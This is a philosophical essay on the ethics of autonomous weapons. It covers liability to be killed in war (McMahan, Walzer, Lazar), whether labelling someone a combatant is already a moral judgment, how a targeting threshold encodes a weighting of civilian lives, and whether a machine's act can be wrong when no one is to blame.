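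Even a perfect translation of statements about persons into statements about actions would not prove the strong claim, which requires showing that the statements about persons are false or meaningless. Glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and although this definition mentions an event, fragility is still a property of the glass. Similarly, a definition of rights in terms of other people's actions would explain what it is for a child to have a right without showing that she has none.

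### McMahan and Walzer on who may be killed

The most important predicate for targeting is "liable to attack". McMahan says that a person is liable to be killed if he has acted in a way that makes killing him neither wrong him nor violate his rights, even though he has not consented. This definition does not specify which actions make a person liable.

Thomson thinks a person can lack a right against you not to be killed without having done anything. If a villain pushes a man off a cliff and the man will crush you unless you kill him, he lacks that right because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Other philosophers require that he be culpable for the threat. McMahan takes a position in between, requiring moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, through action that lacks objective justification, but not culpability. In his example, a driver who maintains his car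 well and drives carefully loses control of it through bad luck, and it will kill a pedestrian unless she blows it up. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to be killed because he chose to set a dangerous object moving and knew that this carried a tiny risk. He thinks the falling man is not liable because the man made no such choice.

The verdict on the driver is disputed, and McMahan admits that the difference between driver and pedestrian is slight. The pedestrian could also have foreseen some danger in walking beside a road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Seth Lazar, who asks why the driver should bear all the harm when the two could toss a coin to decide who bears it.

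*Killing in War* (McMahan 2009) applied this account to soldiers, and *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (McMahan 2011) restates and defends it. A person's liability depends on what he does, not on the group he belongs to. It varies with how much wrongful harm is expected, how much he contributes to it, whether it is foreseeable, whether he intends it, what excuses he has, whether others are more responsible, and how far harming him would reduce the danger. McMahan concludes from these criteria that most "unjust combatants", soldiers who fight without a just cause, are liable to attack. This includes many who never hurt anyone, since they go armed into a war zone ready to kill if they have to. Most civilians on the same side are not liable, because a vote or a tax payment makes a negligible difference to the war.

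Soldiers who fight for a just cause are not normally liable either, however many of the enemy they shoot. But they become liable if they pursue that cause by terrorist means, according to a passage from McMahan's book quoted in a review published by the Mises Institute. McMahan says the Allies did this when they bombed German and Japanese cities.

This contradicts the view that Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis* describes it as the view that combatants have an equal right to kill other combatants, regardless of the justice of their cause. For Walzer, whether a war is just and whether soldiers fight it justly are separate questions, and soldiers are responsible only for how they fight. Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, sets out two of Walzer's arguments. The first is that if killing an enemy soldier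 for an unjust cause were simply murder, it would be as wrong as killing a civilian, and rules that protect civilians in particular would have no basis. The second is that treating all soldiers who fight for an unjust cause as criminals would ignore how young, ignorant and frightened many of them are.

Lang thinks neither argument gives unjust combatants a justification. Killing a civilian can be worse than killing a soldier even if both are wrong, and ignorance and fear are at most excuses. But he thinks the excuse can be a good one. He imagines a man who works for a company that recovers stolen goods. Through error or corruption, the company sometimes sends its staff on what are really robberies, and the man would refuse to go if he knew. McMahan doubts that many unjust combatants resemble this man. He suspects few would refuse to fight if they stopped believing in their cause, and says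 soldiers can do a good deal to find out whether it is just.

A more damaging objection is what Lazar calls the responsibility dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, then many civilians on the unjust side are liable too, and McMahan's view permits something like total war against them. If it takes more than a little, many soldiers are not liable, and hardly any war could be fought without wronging them. McMahan replies that soldiers impose far more risk than civilians do. He compares civilians to ordinary drivers, and soldiers to a driver who is looking for a particular person to run over. This seems right about riflemen. It is less convincing for a clerk on an aircraft carrier, where McMahan has to argue that the crew is necessary to the flights and trained to fight if needed. Lazar defends conclusions close to Walzer's, but on different grounds.

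Now suppose that the man by the wall is firing at soldiers who have invaded his country without just cause. Walzer thinks they do him no wrong by shooting back, while McMahan thinks they do, since he has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. The camera records the same rifle and uniform whether he is a just or an unjust combatant. McMahan does not want the law to distinguish between the two, at least for now, partly because they are so hard to tell apart. He also often thinks it inappropriate to blame soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side. His disagreement with Walzer is about which people have lost a moral protection, and it is hard to see how anyone could state it while holding that no moral predicate applies to persons.

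### Reducing liability to a claim about actions

One could try to state the disagreement as one about killings, by defining "y is liable to be killed" as "killing y, for this end and in these conditions, would not wrong y".

The definition explains how someone can be liable to be killed for one purpose and not for another. McMahan imagines a villain in an alley who keeps pulling the trigger of a gun that you have secretly unloaded, while another villain aims at you from a basement window. You can survive only by shooting the man in the alley, so that his body blocks the window. McMahan's intuition, which he says not everyone shares, is that this would not wrong the man. Killing him for his organs would be different, although McMahan isn't sure a principled line separates the two cases.

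The words "in these conditions" also matter. Frowe, in *Liability and Necessity*, quotes a passage of *Killing in War* in which McMahan writes that nobody can be liable to a harm that is unnecessary for a relevant goal. Suppose the people under fire could save themselves just as easily by closing a steel door. The gunman is then not liable to be killed, though his aim, motives and past are unchanged. Because his liability depends on whether there is a door nearby, it does not look like a property of his character, and this may be the best evidence for the reduction.

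Philosophers disagree about what the conditions should include. According to *Forfeiture and Self-Defense*, an aggressor forfeits his rights only against necessary defensive force, and only to people who know that the force is necessary. Miller (2016), in *Shooting to Kill*, argues that a culpable attacker suspends his right even when the defender has no need to kill him. But Miller also holds that each of us has a separate right against every other person, so an attacker can suspend his right against his victim and keep it against a passer-by, who might still be justified in overriding it. If so, the definition has to mention who does the killing.

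It would be a mistake to replace "would not wrong y" with "would be permissible", as McMahan's case of a bomber pilot in a just war shows. The pilot is about to destroy a military facility on a border, and the blast will kill innocent civilians on the neutral side. Their deaths are a proportionate side effect, so we can assume that he is justified. The civilians have an anti-aircraft gun, and McMahan thinks that they may shoot him down, because people need not always submit to being wronged, even by a justified act. But the pilot is not liable, because he acts with justification. Shooting him down would therefore wrong him, and he may kill the civilians in self-defence, although they are not liable either. Conversely, an attack on a liable man in a crowded school might not wrong him but still be impermissible because of the children.

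The case also bears on McMahan's dispute with Walzer. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan discusses Uwe Steinhoff's objection that soldiers with a just cause often threaten innocent people with wrongful harm, so by McMahan's own criterion they are liable too, and combatants are moral equals after all. The treatment of the pilot offers the answer that justification defeats liability. Critics can reply that someone who is about to wrong innocent people has surely compromised his own protection against attack, however good his reasons.

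The definition is too broad, though. If a dying man asks a friend to end his suffering and freely consents to being killed, the killing may not wrong him, but he is not liable to it. A boulder rolling towards a village also meets the definition, since nobody can wrong a boulder by blowing it up. McMahan's own wording excludes both cases because it refers to how the person has acted. The definition therefore needs another clause: *because of something y has done*, killing y, for this end and in these conditions, would not wrong y.

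With that clause, the definition may well pick out the right people, but the clause is about y. A determined reductionist will answer that what y has done is an action, so all the moral judgments are still about actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 proposal by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich that would support this answer. They argue that a threatener can be liable simply because he acts impermissibly, all things considered, even if he threatens to wrong nobody.

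But the action must also be y's, and y must be responsible for it. The careful driver and the man falling from the cliff are both about to crush someone. On McMahan's account, they differ in that only the driver is responsible for the danger. Responsibility is a relation between a person and a threat, so it cannot be stated by describing the threat alone. The reduction therefore leaves out the fact about the person that explains why killing him would not wrong him.

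The strong claim therefore fails, but the weak claim survives. Liability is not a counterexample to the weak claim, because "liable to be killed" does not mean "permissible to kill" and so is not a deontic predicate applied to persons. The civilians may kill the pilot although he is not liable, and nobody may attack the man in the school while he is there, although he is liable. When the man by the wall raises his hands, the act of shooting him becomes forbidden. This is partly because of a fact about him, that he has stopped fighting, but nobody has to reclassify him as a civilian.

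## The view that classifying a person as a target is already a moral judgment

So far, we have treated "combatant" as a plain description that leaves open what anyone may do to the man it describes. Many critics of autonomous weapons think that, in targeting, labeling the man by the wall a combatant is already a moral judgment about him.

If classifying a person as a target is already a moral judgment, an ethical governor applies its rules too late. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, observes that Arkin's governor can apply its coded rules only after something has classified the people in front of the weapon, and that this classification depends heavily on context. Even flawless rules would be of little use if the difficult moral judgment lay in the classification. Critics have several different reasons for thinking that it does, and some are much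 better than others.

### Reading intentions

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that it is tempting but wrong to treat the rule of distinction as a "sorting rule" that puts every individual definitively into one of two boxes. His example is the civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. On behalf of the ICRC, Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, drew up criteria for what counts as taking part. In the passages that Asaro quotes, an act has to meet three requirements:

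- **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects against direct attack.
- **Direct causation.** One can reasonably expect the act, or a coordinated military operation of which it is an integral part, to cause that harm in a single causal step.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The specific design of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

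Suppose a farmer fires a rifle from behind his barn at soldiers in the yard. If he is shooting to help the opposing army, he meets all three requirements, and the soldiers may attack him. If the soldiers are murdering his family and he is trying to stop them, the belligerent nexus is missing and he keeps his protection as a civilian. A camera behind the barn would record the same footage in both cases.

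Surrender raises a similar difficulty because it also depends on intention. Raised hands usually signal surrender, but the man by the wall might raise his to climb over. Maya Brehm doubts that anyone can encode such categories adequately. In *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, she writes that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even combined with data about clothes, gestures, height and location. She thinks that applying these concepts requires value judgments about the particular circumstances.

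But why the farmer is firing is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer. A historian could investigate it fifty years later without having an opinion on whether the soldiers should have shot him. Strictly speaking, the third requirement also concerns what the act is designed to do rather than what the farmer feels, so an observer who knew enough about the situation might be able to settle it without knowing his thoughts. Values do affect some borderline decisions, such as how likely a harm must be before it counts. But Melzer is more confident than Asaro about the ordinary cases, and his guidance says that the requirements together "permit a reliable distinction". The argument from intentions is therefore mostly that machines will classify people wrongly.

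That means the argument could weaken as machines improve. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives, as legal judgment requires. Language models now argue both sides of a legal question competently, so it would be unwise to rest much on his claim. But Asaro's case does not depend entirely on it, because he separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks the moral question would remain open even if machines could make the decisions well enough.

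### A label that licenses killing

Another argument starts from the law, which lets soldiers attack enemy combatants who are still in the fight. Calling someone a combatant therefore means saying that others may kill him, and the critic infers that whoever applies the label has decided that they may kill him.

A classification can permit an action without being a moral judgment. A bartender who reads a date of birth and concludes that a customer is over eighteen is only describing the customer. The permission to serve the customer comes from a rule that other people made. "Combatant" can work in the same way. It applies to members of a state's armed forces, and whether a man belongs to an army is not a moral question. Calling him a combatant also does not mean that he is morally liable to attack, which McMahan would deny of most soldiers with a just cause.

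How close the label comes to a decision depends on what the rest of the software does with it. If a weapon fires whenever its classifier returns "combatant", no person or program can stop the attack after that, so choosing the conditions for the label amounts to choosing whom to kill. In Arkin's governor, the label only lets the attack proceed to the next check. But the same program relabels a soldier who has surrendered as a noncombatant, although he still belongs to his army. The new label is a verdict about how to treat him, not a description of him, and the critics are right that labels of this kind are already moral judgments.

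The sociologist Lucy Suchman makes a more radical objection in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*. She argues that claims about accurate weapons conflate the relation between a weapon and its designated target with the relation between that target and the people whom it would be legitimate to attack. A missile can land within a metre of the man it was aimed at even if he is a wedding guest, and improving the missile would not correct the mistake of targeting him.

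She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 dead, 52 were high-profile targets, 534 were civilians, 190 were children, and the remaining 2,565, more than three quarters of the total, were listed as "other". The figures show how hard it would be to measure how well a machine classifies people, because that requires knowing the right answers, and nobody has established one for most of these people. They are not evidence of how well a machine would do, since human crews flew the drones.

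Suchman also questions whether stable, complete categories exist before someone starts classifying. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, set out to automate the labelling of drone video. People first labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, and she asks what those categories were. If, for example, the people labelling the training images assume that any man of military age is a fighter, software trained on their labels will repeat the assumption, and it will score very well when its developers test it against more labels from the same people. Suchman quotes the security scholar Lauren Wilcox on a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which US forces killed 23 unarmed people. Wilcox doubts that sharper vision would prevent such mistakes when the people watching already feel that the bodies on the screen are dangerous.

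This argument is strong for the labels "militant", "terrorist" and "abnormal activity". It is much weaker for a conscript in uniform, who is in the army whether or not a drone ever sees him. Suchman herself complains that profiling by ethnicity and behaviour has replaced the uniform as the sign of a combatant, which suggests that the uniform was a better sign.

### People as patterns of sensor data

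A weapon detects heat, shapes, movement or pressure rather than combatants as such, and its makers treat some pattern in these as standing for a target. In *Target profiles*, an earlier 2019 paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes calls this pattern a target profile, meaning the set of conditions under which a weapon applies force. The weapon's sensors must detect at least some of these conditions.

Landmines have the simplest profiles. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150. Soldiers match the first profile, but so do civilians, cows, cars and most two-year-olds. Although "more than 10 kilograms" contains no moral word, an engineer who sets the spring at that figure has determined that the mine will explode under a small child, perhaps without having thought about it. Moyes argues that a commander who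 uses any such weapon has to understand everything that fits its profile, including what nobody intended to attack. This can be impossible when machine learning produced the profile, because the features that trigger a false match may be ones a person would not notice.

Moyes also objects that a weapon of this kind kills people merely as "producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics", which he thinks dehumanises soldiers as much as civilians. It is hard to know how far to take this objection. A gunner who shells a trench at night has no more information about the individuals in it than a mine has about whoever steps on it. Moyes puts artillery in a separate category because a person has chosen where and when the shell will land. That difference is real, but it concerns who made the decision, not the reduction of people to data. If that reduction is itself wrong,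 much ordinary warfare is wrong in the same way.

His point about the burden of proof is more specific to software. Some designers propose adding profiles of things the weapon must not hit, so that it attacks a target of a certain type unless it detects, for example, an ambulance nearby. Under the law, however, people and objects count as civilian unless there is evidence that they are not. A list of exceptions protects only those the sensors can recognise and leaves everyone else to make themselves recognisable. Brehm sees the same danger in clearing civilians out of an area before activating the weapon, because anyone who strays in may then have to show that they are not a target. She cites Arkin's governor as a prime example of an "imaginary techno-fix".

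The governor can be partly defended on this point. Its prohibitions consist of recognisable exceptions, such as cemeteries and hospitals, so they don't protect a school that nobody put on the list. But its first check requires the software to classify the target as lawful with sufficient certainty. A person whom the software can't classify is therefore safe from direct attack, as long as the required certainty is high enough.

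### What a threshold says about the value of a life

In Arkin's governor, the threshold τ sets how certain the system must be that a person is a legitimate target. A short calculation shows that choosing this number involves a moral choice, even though it looks like an engineering setting.

Let *q* be the probability that a person is a combatant. Count the harm of sparing a combatant as 1 and the harm of killing a civilian as *k*, and suppose for now that killing a combatant and sparing a civilian do no harm. An attack then has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*k*, and holding fire has an expected harm of *q*. The attack is the less harmful option only if (1 − *q*)*k* is smaller than *q*, which is the same as saying that

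*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

| How many times as bad it is to kill a civilian as to spare a combatant (*k*) | Probability of "combatant" that an attack must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 49 | 0.98 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

A programmer who sets τ at 0.95 is therefore acting as if killing a civilian were 19 times as bad as letting a combatant go. The man by the wall, at 0.96, is above the threshold for anyone who puts *k* below 24. Small changes in τ have large effects near the top of the scale, where moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight on a civilian's life.

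The formula applies only if such harms can be weighed against each other. Someone who thinks that a civilian's right not to be killed should not be traded against military advantage will reject the calculation, whatever the value of *k*. That person still has to justify some threshold, because with any τ below 1 the weapon will sometimes kill a civilian by mistake, and a τ of 1 would in practice rule out every attack.

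The formula also counts killing a combatant as harmless, so labeling someone a combatant already involves a moral judgment. If many combatants are not morally liable to attack, killing them is a serious harm too. If that harm is on average half as bad as sparing them, then with *k* at 9 the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. The harm of sparing a combatant also varies enormously between a sniper taking aim and an army cook asleep in a truck, so a single τ for the class "combatant" will be wrong for at least one of them.

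Even with the right threshold, it is easy to compare it with the classifier's accuracy instead of the probability that a flagged person is a combatant. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, of whom 50 are combatants, and a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about each group. On average it will flag 47.5 of the 50 combatants and 47.5 of the 950 civilians, so a flagged person is a combatant only half the time. A weapon that fired at everyone flagged would kill as many civilians as combatants, despite the classifier's 95 per cent accuracy. By the formula, a probability of one half justifies an attack only if killing a civilian is less bad than sparing a combatant. To raise that probability to nine in ten in this town, the classifier would have to be right about 99.4 per cent of the time for each group.

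The software is not at fault, since the same classifier would do much better in a crowd of 500 combatants and 500 civilians. It would flag 475 combatants and 25 civilians, so 95 per cent of the people it flagged would be combatants. The label "combatant, 96 per cent" is therefore worth little unless whoever calibrated it knew roughly what mix of combatants and civilians the weapon would be used among.

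The law gives no value for *k*. Case Matrix Network, a website on international criminal law, quotes the trial judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. To convict an attacker, however, the prosecution must show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Taken literally, the rule about doubt would require certainty, while the test for conviction allows for honest and reasonable mistakes. These standards are far apart, and whoever sets τ has to choose a value between them.

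### Setting the threshold in the open

A defender of the descriptive view can accept all these calculations, because the moral judgment lies in the choice of threshold, not in the class. "Combatant" would still mean a member of the armed forces, and the software would estimate the probability that the man is one. People would choose τ, publish it with their reasons and answer for it. Others could then see and dispute the moral judgment, which they cannot do for most decisions that soldiers make under fire.

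That is a good answer to most of the threshold argument. It works for classes that can be defined descriptively, such as membership of an army, but much less well for "militant", where Suchman's doubts apply. Publishing the number is also not enough. People choose τ before the mission, for the mix of people and the kinds of threat they expect, and a weapon that drifts from a trench line into a village still uses the old value. The specification would have to state those expectations and require the weapon to stop when they no longer hold.

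One way to keep them true is to limit where the weapon operates. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow endorses the suggestion that confining autonomous weapons to narrow domains may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. For example, if 950 of the 1,000 people were combatants, the classifier from the town would flag 902.5 of them and only 2.5 civilians, so more than 99 per cent of those flagged would be combatants. But restricting the area does not protect a soldier inside it who has surrendered or is lying wounded, because the classifier would still correctly flag him as a combatant.

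### Weapons that target objects

A more drastic way to avoid judging people is to build weapons that do not target them. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) distinguishes anti-personnel systems, which are designed to target human beings, from anti-materiel systems, which target objects such as vehicles, aircraft or incoming missiles. These objects often have distinctive markers, and machines generally identify them more reliably than they identify people and their status. Missiles also cannot surrender and have no rights to lose, so a system that targets them does not have to judge either matter.

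The distinction does not remove every moral judgment. Anti-materiel weapons can kill people, sometimes by design, since most tanks have crews. Some objects are also as hard to classify as their owners. Moyes notes that a profile based on the heat of vehicle engines would match civilian vehicles too, so it could match a bus. Suchman asks what could possibly constitute the profile of an "ISIS pickup truck". Whether a pickup is a military object depends on who is using it and what for, so classifying it still requires a judgment about people.

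Brehm lists precedents for such a line: the prohibitions on exploding bullets and blinding lasers, the stricter treatment of anti-personnel mines, and the customary rule against using incendiary weapons on people. She argues for a prohibition on targeting people with autonomous weapons, but warns against stopping there, because many of her objections also apply to anti-materiel weapons. By 2019 the ICRC had suggested, in a passage she quotes, that ethical concerns "perhaps" ruled out anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

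Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November 2026, report that the treaty's expert group has agreed to define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without an operator stepping in. The definition does not prohibit these weapons, and it depends on whether a weapon can kill, whatever its target. Lundgren and Wood object that it is far too broad, since debris from an intercepted object can fall on a populated area. A system that only shoots at incoming missiles could therefore meet the same definition as one that shoots at people, although only the second has to classify a human being.

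## The view that a machine's action can be right or wrong without anyone being to blame

Suppose the man by the wall has raised his hands and an autonomous weapon kills him anyway. The engineers tested the weapon properly, the commander had good evidence for deploying it there, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fault that made it fire. Many people would still want to call the attack wrong, not just unfortunate. The best-known theory that might let them do so is the "mind-less morality" that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders defend in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In this theory, something can be a moral agent without having free will, mental states or responsibility.

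### Moral agents without minds

In this theory, an agent is a system that changes from one state to another and meets three criteria:

- **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it.
- **Adaptability.** Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

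In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi adds that an agent is a moral agent if it can perform "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. Killing a man who is surrendering is clearly such an action.

Whether a system meets the three criteria depends on which features an observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. For example, Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961, uses about 300 matchboxes full of coloured beads to learn noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position and each bead for a move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves Menace made, and after a win adds more of them. Someone who watches many games sees Menace change how it plays, but someone who can also see into the boxes sees it follow one fixed rule throughout. Floridi and Sanders therefore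 count Menace as an agent at the level of the games but not at the level of the beads.

If a weapon's classifier stops learning when training ends and its governor's rules are locked, the weapon may not adapt during a mission. By this test it is then not a moral agent, however many people it kills. Arkin's ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from a robot as its "guilt" variable rises, is a less clear case. A soldier watching the robot would think it had learned from its mistakes, while its programmer would see a fixed rule comparing two numbers. The theory would then have the awkward result that the same strike is a moral agent's act at the soldier's level but not at the programmer's. A defender can say that some levels suit moral questions better than others, but would then have to explain why not knowing the code makes a level more suitable.

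Floridi and Sanders also separate accountability from responsibility. In a passage quoted in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), they call an agent accountable for something if the agent is its source and it can be judged morally good or evil. To be responsible as well, the agent needs "the right intentional states". "Accountable" here means only being the source of the good or evil, not having to answer for it, as the word normally suggests. Floridi gives the example of search-and-rescue dogs. People praise them for saving lives, but to the dogs it is a game, so they are accountable for the rescues without being responsible for them. He thinks recognising such agents would make us less likely to assign responsibility "at any cost" by hunting for a human culprit behind every evil.

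This theory does not establish that a weapon can act wrongly. "Morally qualifiable" concerns good and evil, and an act can cause evil without being wrong, as when soldiers justifiably destroy an ammunition depot and the blast kills a child. Floridi and Sanders do offer a standard for judging agents, based on a threshold for something an observer can measure. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. For a weapon, the threshold might be a maximum number of civilian deaths per attack. One violation in ten thousand attacks would then make the weapon evil, which is a harsher standard than anyone applies to soldiers. More importantly, people would have chosen the number, and a thing can fail a standard that people set without having had a duty to meet it, as a leaking kettle does.

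### Guard dogs and cash machines

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this theory but requires more of a moral agent. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, we must be able to explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and it must behave as if it understands that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. Sullins means "autonomous" in the engineer's sense, so a remotely piloted drone fails the first requirement. The robot need only appear to have these intentions and beliefs. A robotic nurse would qualify if we could make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it believed it had a duty to care for its patients.

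In a revised version of the paper, Sullins answers an objection from Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe (the "good" act) or to drop it (the "bad" one). Bringsjord argues that PERI does whatever its program determines, and that adding a random factor would make it unpredictable but not free. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape people in much the same way, so a test that PERI fails would disqualify us too. He also defends levels of abstraction by arguing that an observer who could see only the mechanical operations of our bodies would not find agency in us either.

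That is a fair point about observers, but his own requirements make a machine's moral agency depend on how well people understand it. Anyone who has read the four checks in Arkin's governor can explain each of its refusals without supposing that it intends anything or feels bound by a duty. If a large neural network controlled a weapon, observers might have no better explanation for what it did than "it was trying to kill him". If researchers later worked out what the network was doing, the weapon would stop being a moral agent, although nothing in it had changed.

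Sullins is more cautious about war than his theory might suggest. He would treat war machines like guard dogs and give most of the praise or blame to the people who own and operate them. Even so, he quotes Arkin's complaint that his position "unnecessarily complicates" the assignment of responsibility.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) offers a scale instead of a single test. The weapons in the right-hand column are not his examples.

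| Kind of agent | What it requires | Moor's example | A comparable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner to be punctual | A landmine |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety | A cash machine that gives out the right amount | A missile that disarms itself when it loses its target |
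| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information and work out what should be done, even when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots | A much more capable version of Arkin's governor |
| Full ethical agent | It also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None |

Arkin's prototype falls between an implicit and an explicit agent. It consults coded rules, but a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the prototype never has to resolve a conflict between them.

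Moor argues that explicit agents don't need consciousness, because a chess program plays well without it. This supports the idea that a machine could reliably pick the right act, and if Ross is correct that motives don't affect rightness, that may be all right action requires. But a good chess move is "good" in Frankena's nonmoral sense. Tolmeijer and colleagues complain that Moor never defines a moral agent. They also say it is debatable whether an autopilot, which would be an implicit ethical agent on his scale, is an agent at all. Moor's scale measures how much ethical information a machine uses, which leaves open whether the machine can do wrong. Moor suggests that we could hold a malfunctioning robot "causally responsible" and repair it, as we already do with lifts.

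### The argument from excuse

A more direct argument for wrongdoing by machines starts from ordinary human cases:

1. A person can do something wrong without being to blame for it.
2. What makes the act wrong in such a case can be what it does to the victim, such as killing someone who has a right not to be killed.
3. A machine can do the same thing to a victim.
4. So a machine's act can be wrong even if nobody is to blame for it.

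The claim that a person can act wrongly without deserving blame is well supported. The gunner in the smoke arguably acted wrongly only on the facts, but a soldier who has not slept for three days, sees the raised hands clearly, and fires in panic acts wrongly on the evidence too. Even so, exhaustion and terror may excuse him almost completely. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also mention the possibility, which they take from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues, that a person in a moral dilemma might act wrongly whatever he does, without deserving blame.

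The claim about victims is more controversial. A man who is shot while surrendering loses his life whether a soldier or a machine fires, but a loss is not always a wrong. People who think that the killer's intentions matter to whether a killing is wrong will say that the victim's loss doesn't settle the question. Thomson's view of rights is more helpful to the argument, because it implies that a man pushed off a cliff violates the rights of anyone he crushes, although he is doing nothing. If a falling body can violate a right, a weapon presumably can too. But it is hard to see why the falling man should differ in this respect from a falling boulder of the same weight, and few people think boulders violate rights. Critics can treat this as a reason to reject Thomson's view of the falling man.

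The worst difficulty is the step from excused people to machines. An excuse explains why someone who had a duty, and could normally have followed it, is not to blame for breaking it this time. The exhausted soldier knows that he must not shoot people who surrender, and after a night's sleep he would have held his fire. So we can say, without blaming him, that he ought to have held his fire. A machine that cannot recognise duties has no excuse in this sense. It is exempt from blame, as a wasp is. We blame neither the soldier nor the weapon, but for different reasons, and excusing the soldier presupposes that he is a moral agent.

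A defender could therefore replace excused people with exempt ones. Suppose a three-year-old finds his father's pistol and shoots his sister. If he did something wrong, then someone can act wrongly without being a responsible agent, and the argument no longer needs excuses. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, recommend comparing robots with children, animals and groups because each comparison brings its own arguments about who can bear responsibility. The child is a difficult case because many people would call the shooting terrible but hesitate to say that the boy had violated a duty. Parents do tell three-year-olds that hitting is wrong, but they may be teaching a rule that will bind the child later.

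The disagreement is over whether a duty can apply to something that is unable to recognise duties. The philosopher Kenneth Himma thinks it cannot. In *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, he treats it as a conceptual truth that anything subject to moral standards is morally responsible for its behaviour under them. If he is right, only beings that are sometimes blameworthy can do wrong without being to blame. The argument from excuse defeats the simpler objection that a machine's act can't be wrong because nobody can blame the machine, but it does not refute Himma.

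The conclusion also requires that no human involved was to blame. This is true by assumption in the opening case, but an argument about excuses cannot show that it is true of a real attack, where investigators might find that someone skipped a test or that a commander ignored a warning.

### Whether "moral agent" still means anything

Himma's claim leads to a broader criticism, which Floridi anticipates. As he describes it, the objection is that identifying a moral agent without responsibility is "empty", so we might as well use "moral agent" and "morally responsible agent" for the same things. He replies that this commits a "juridical fallacy" by assuming that all prescriptive talk is about who is responsible. We can also say, for instance, that the rescue dogs do good and that we should train more of them. Likewise, we can identify a piece of software as a source of evil and modify or delete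 it without putting anyone on trial.

The reply shows that it is useful to identify sources of good and evil that are not people, but not that we have to call them moral agents. Brey (2014) proposes calling them "moral factors" instead, a term for any component of a network that has moral implications. An investigator could record a faulty classifier as a moral factor in the surrendering man's death, and have it replaced, without deciding whether it did wrong. Brey thinks that even future robots that can deliberate about morality will probably lack important features of human agents.

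Floridi could answer that "moral factor" is too broad, since it covers a bad road as well as a weapon that searches for targets by itself. His three criteria do distinguish the two, because a machine that interacts, acts unprompted and learns is harder to predict than a road and gives its designers more to worry about. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to bring out differences between humans and computers, and asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The paper says Floridi and Sanders had not explored such questions deeply. The criteria may therefore be good reasons to supervise a machine more closely, but being unpredictable does not give it duties.

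### Jarvis and the potato field

Philosophers who disagree about whether a machine's act can be wrong often appeal to what it makes sense to say. Stuart and Kneer tested what people do say. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot "who can take his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either the season was dry and many people fell seriously ill, or it was rainy and nobody did. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong Jarvis's action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

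The table gives each factor's average effect as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the factor accounts for after excluding variation due to the other factors.

| What differed between the stories | Effect on wrongness | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 | 0.219 |
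| Whether anyone fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |

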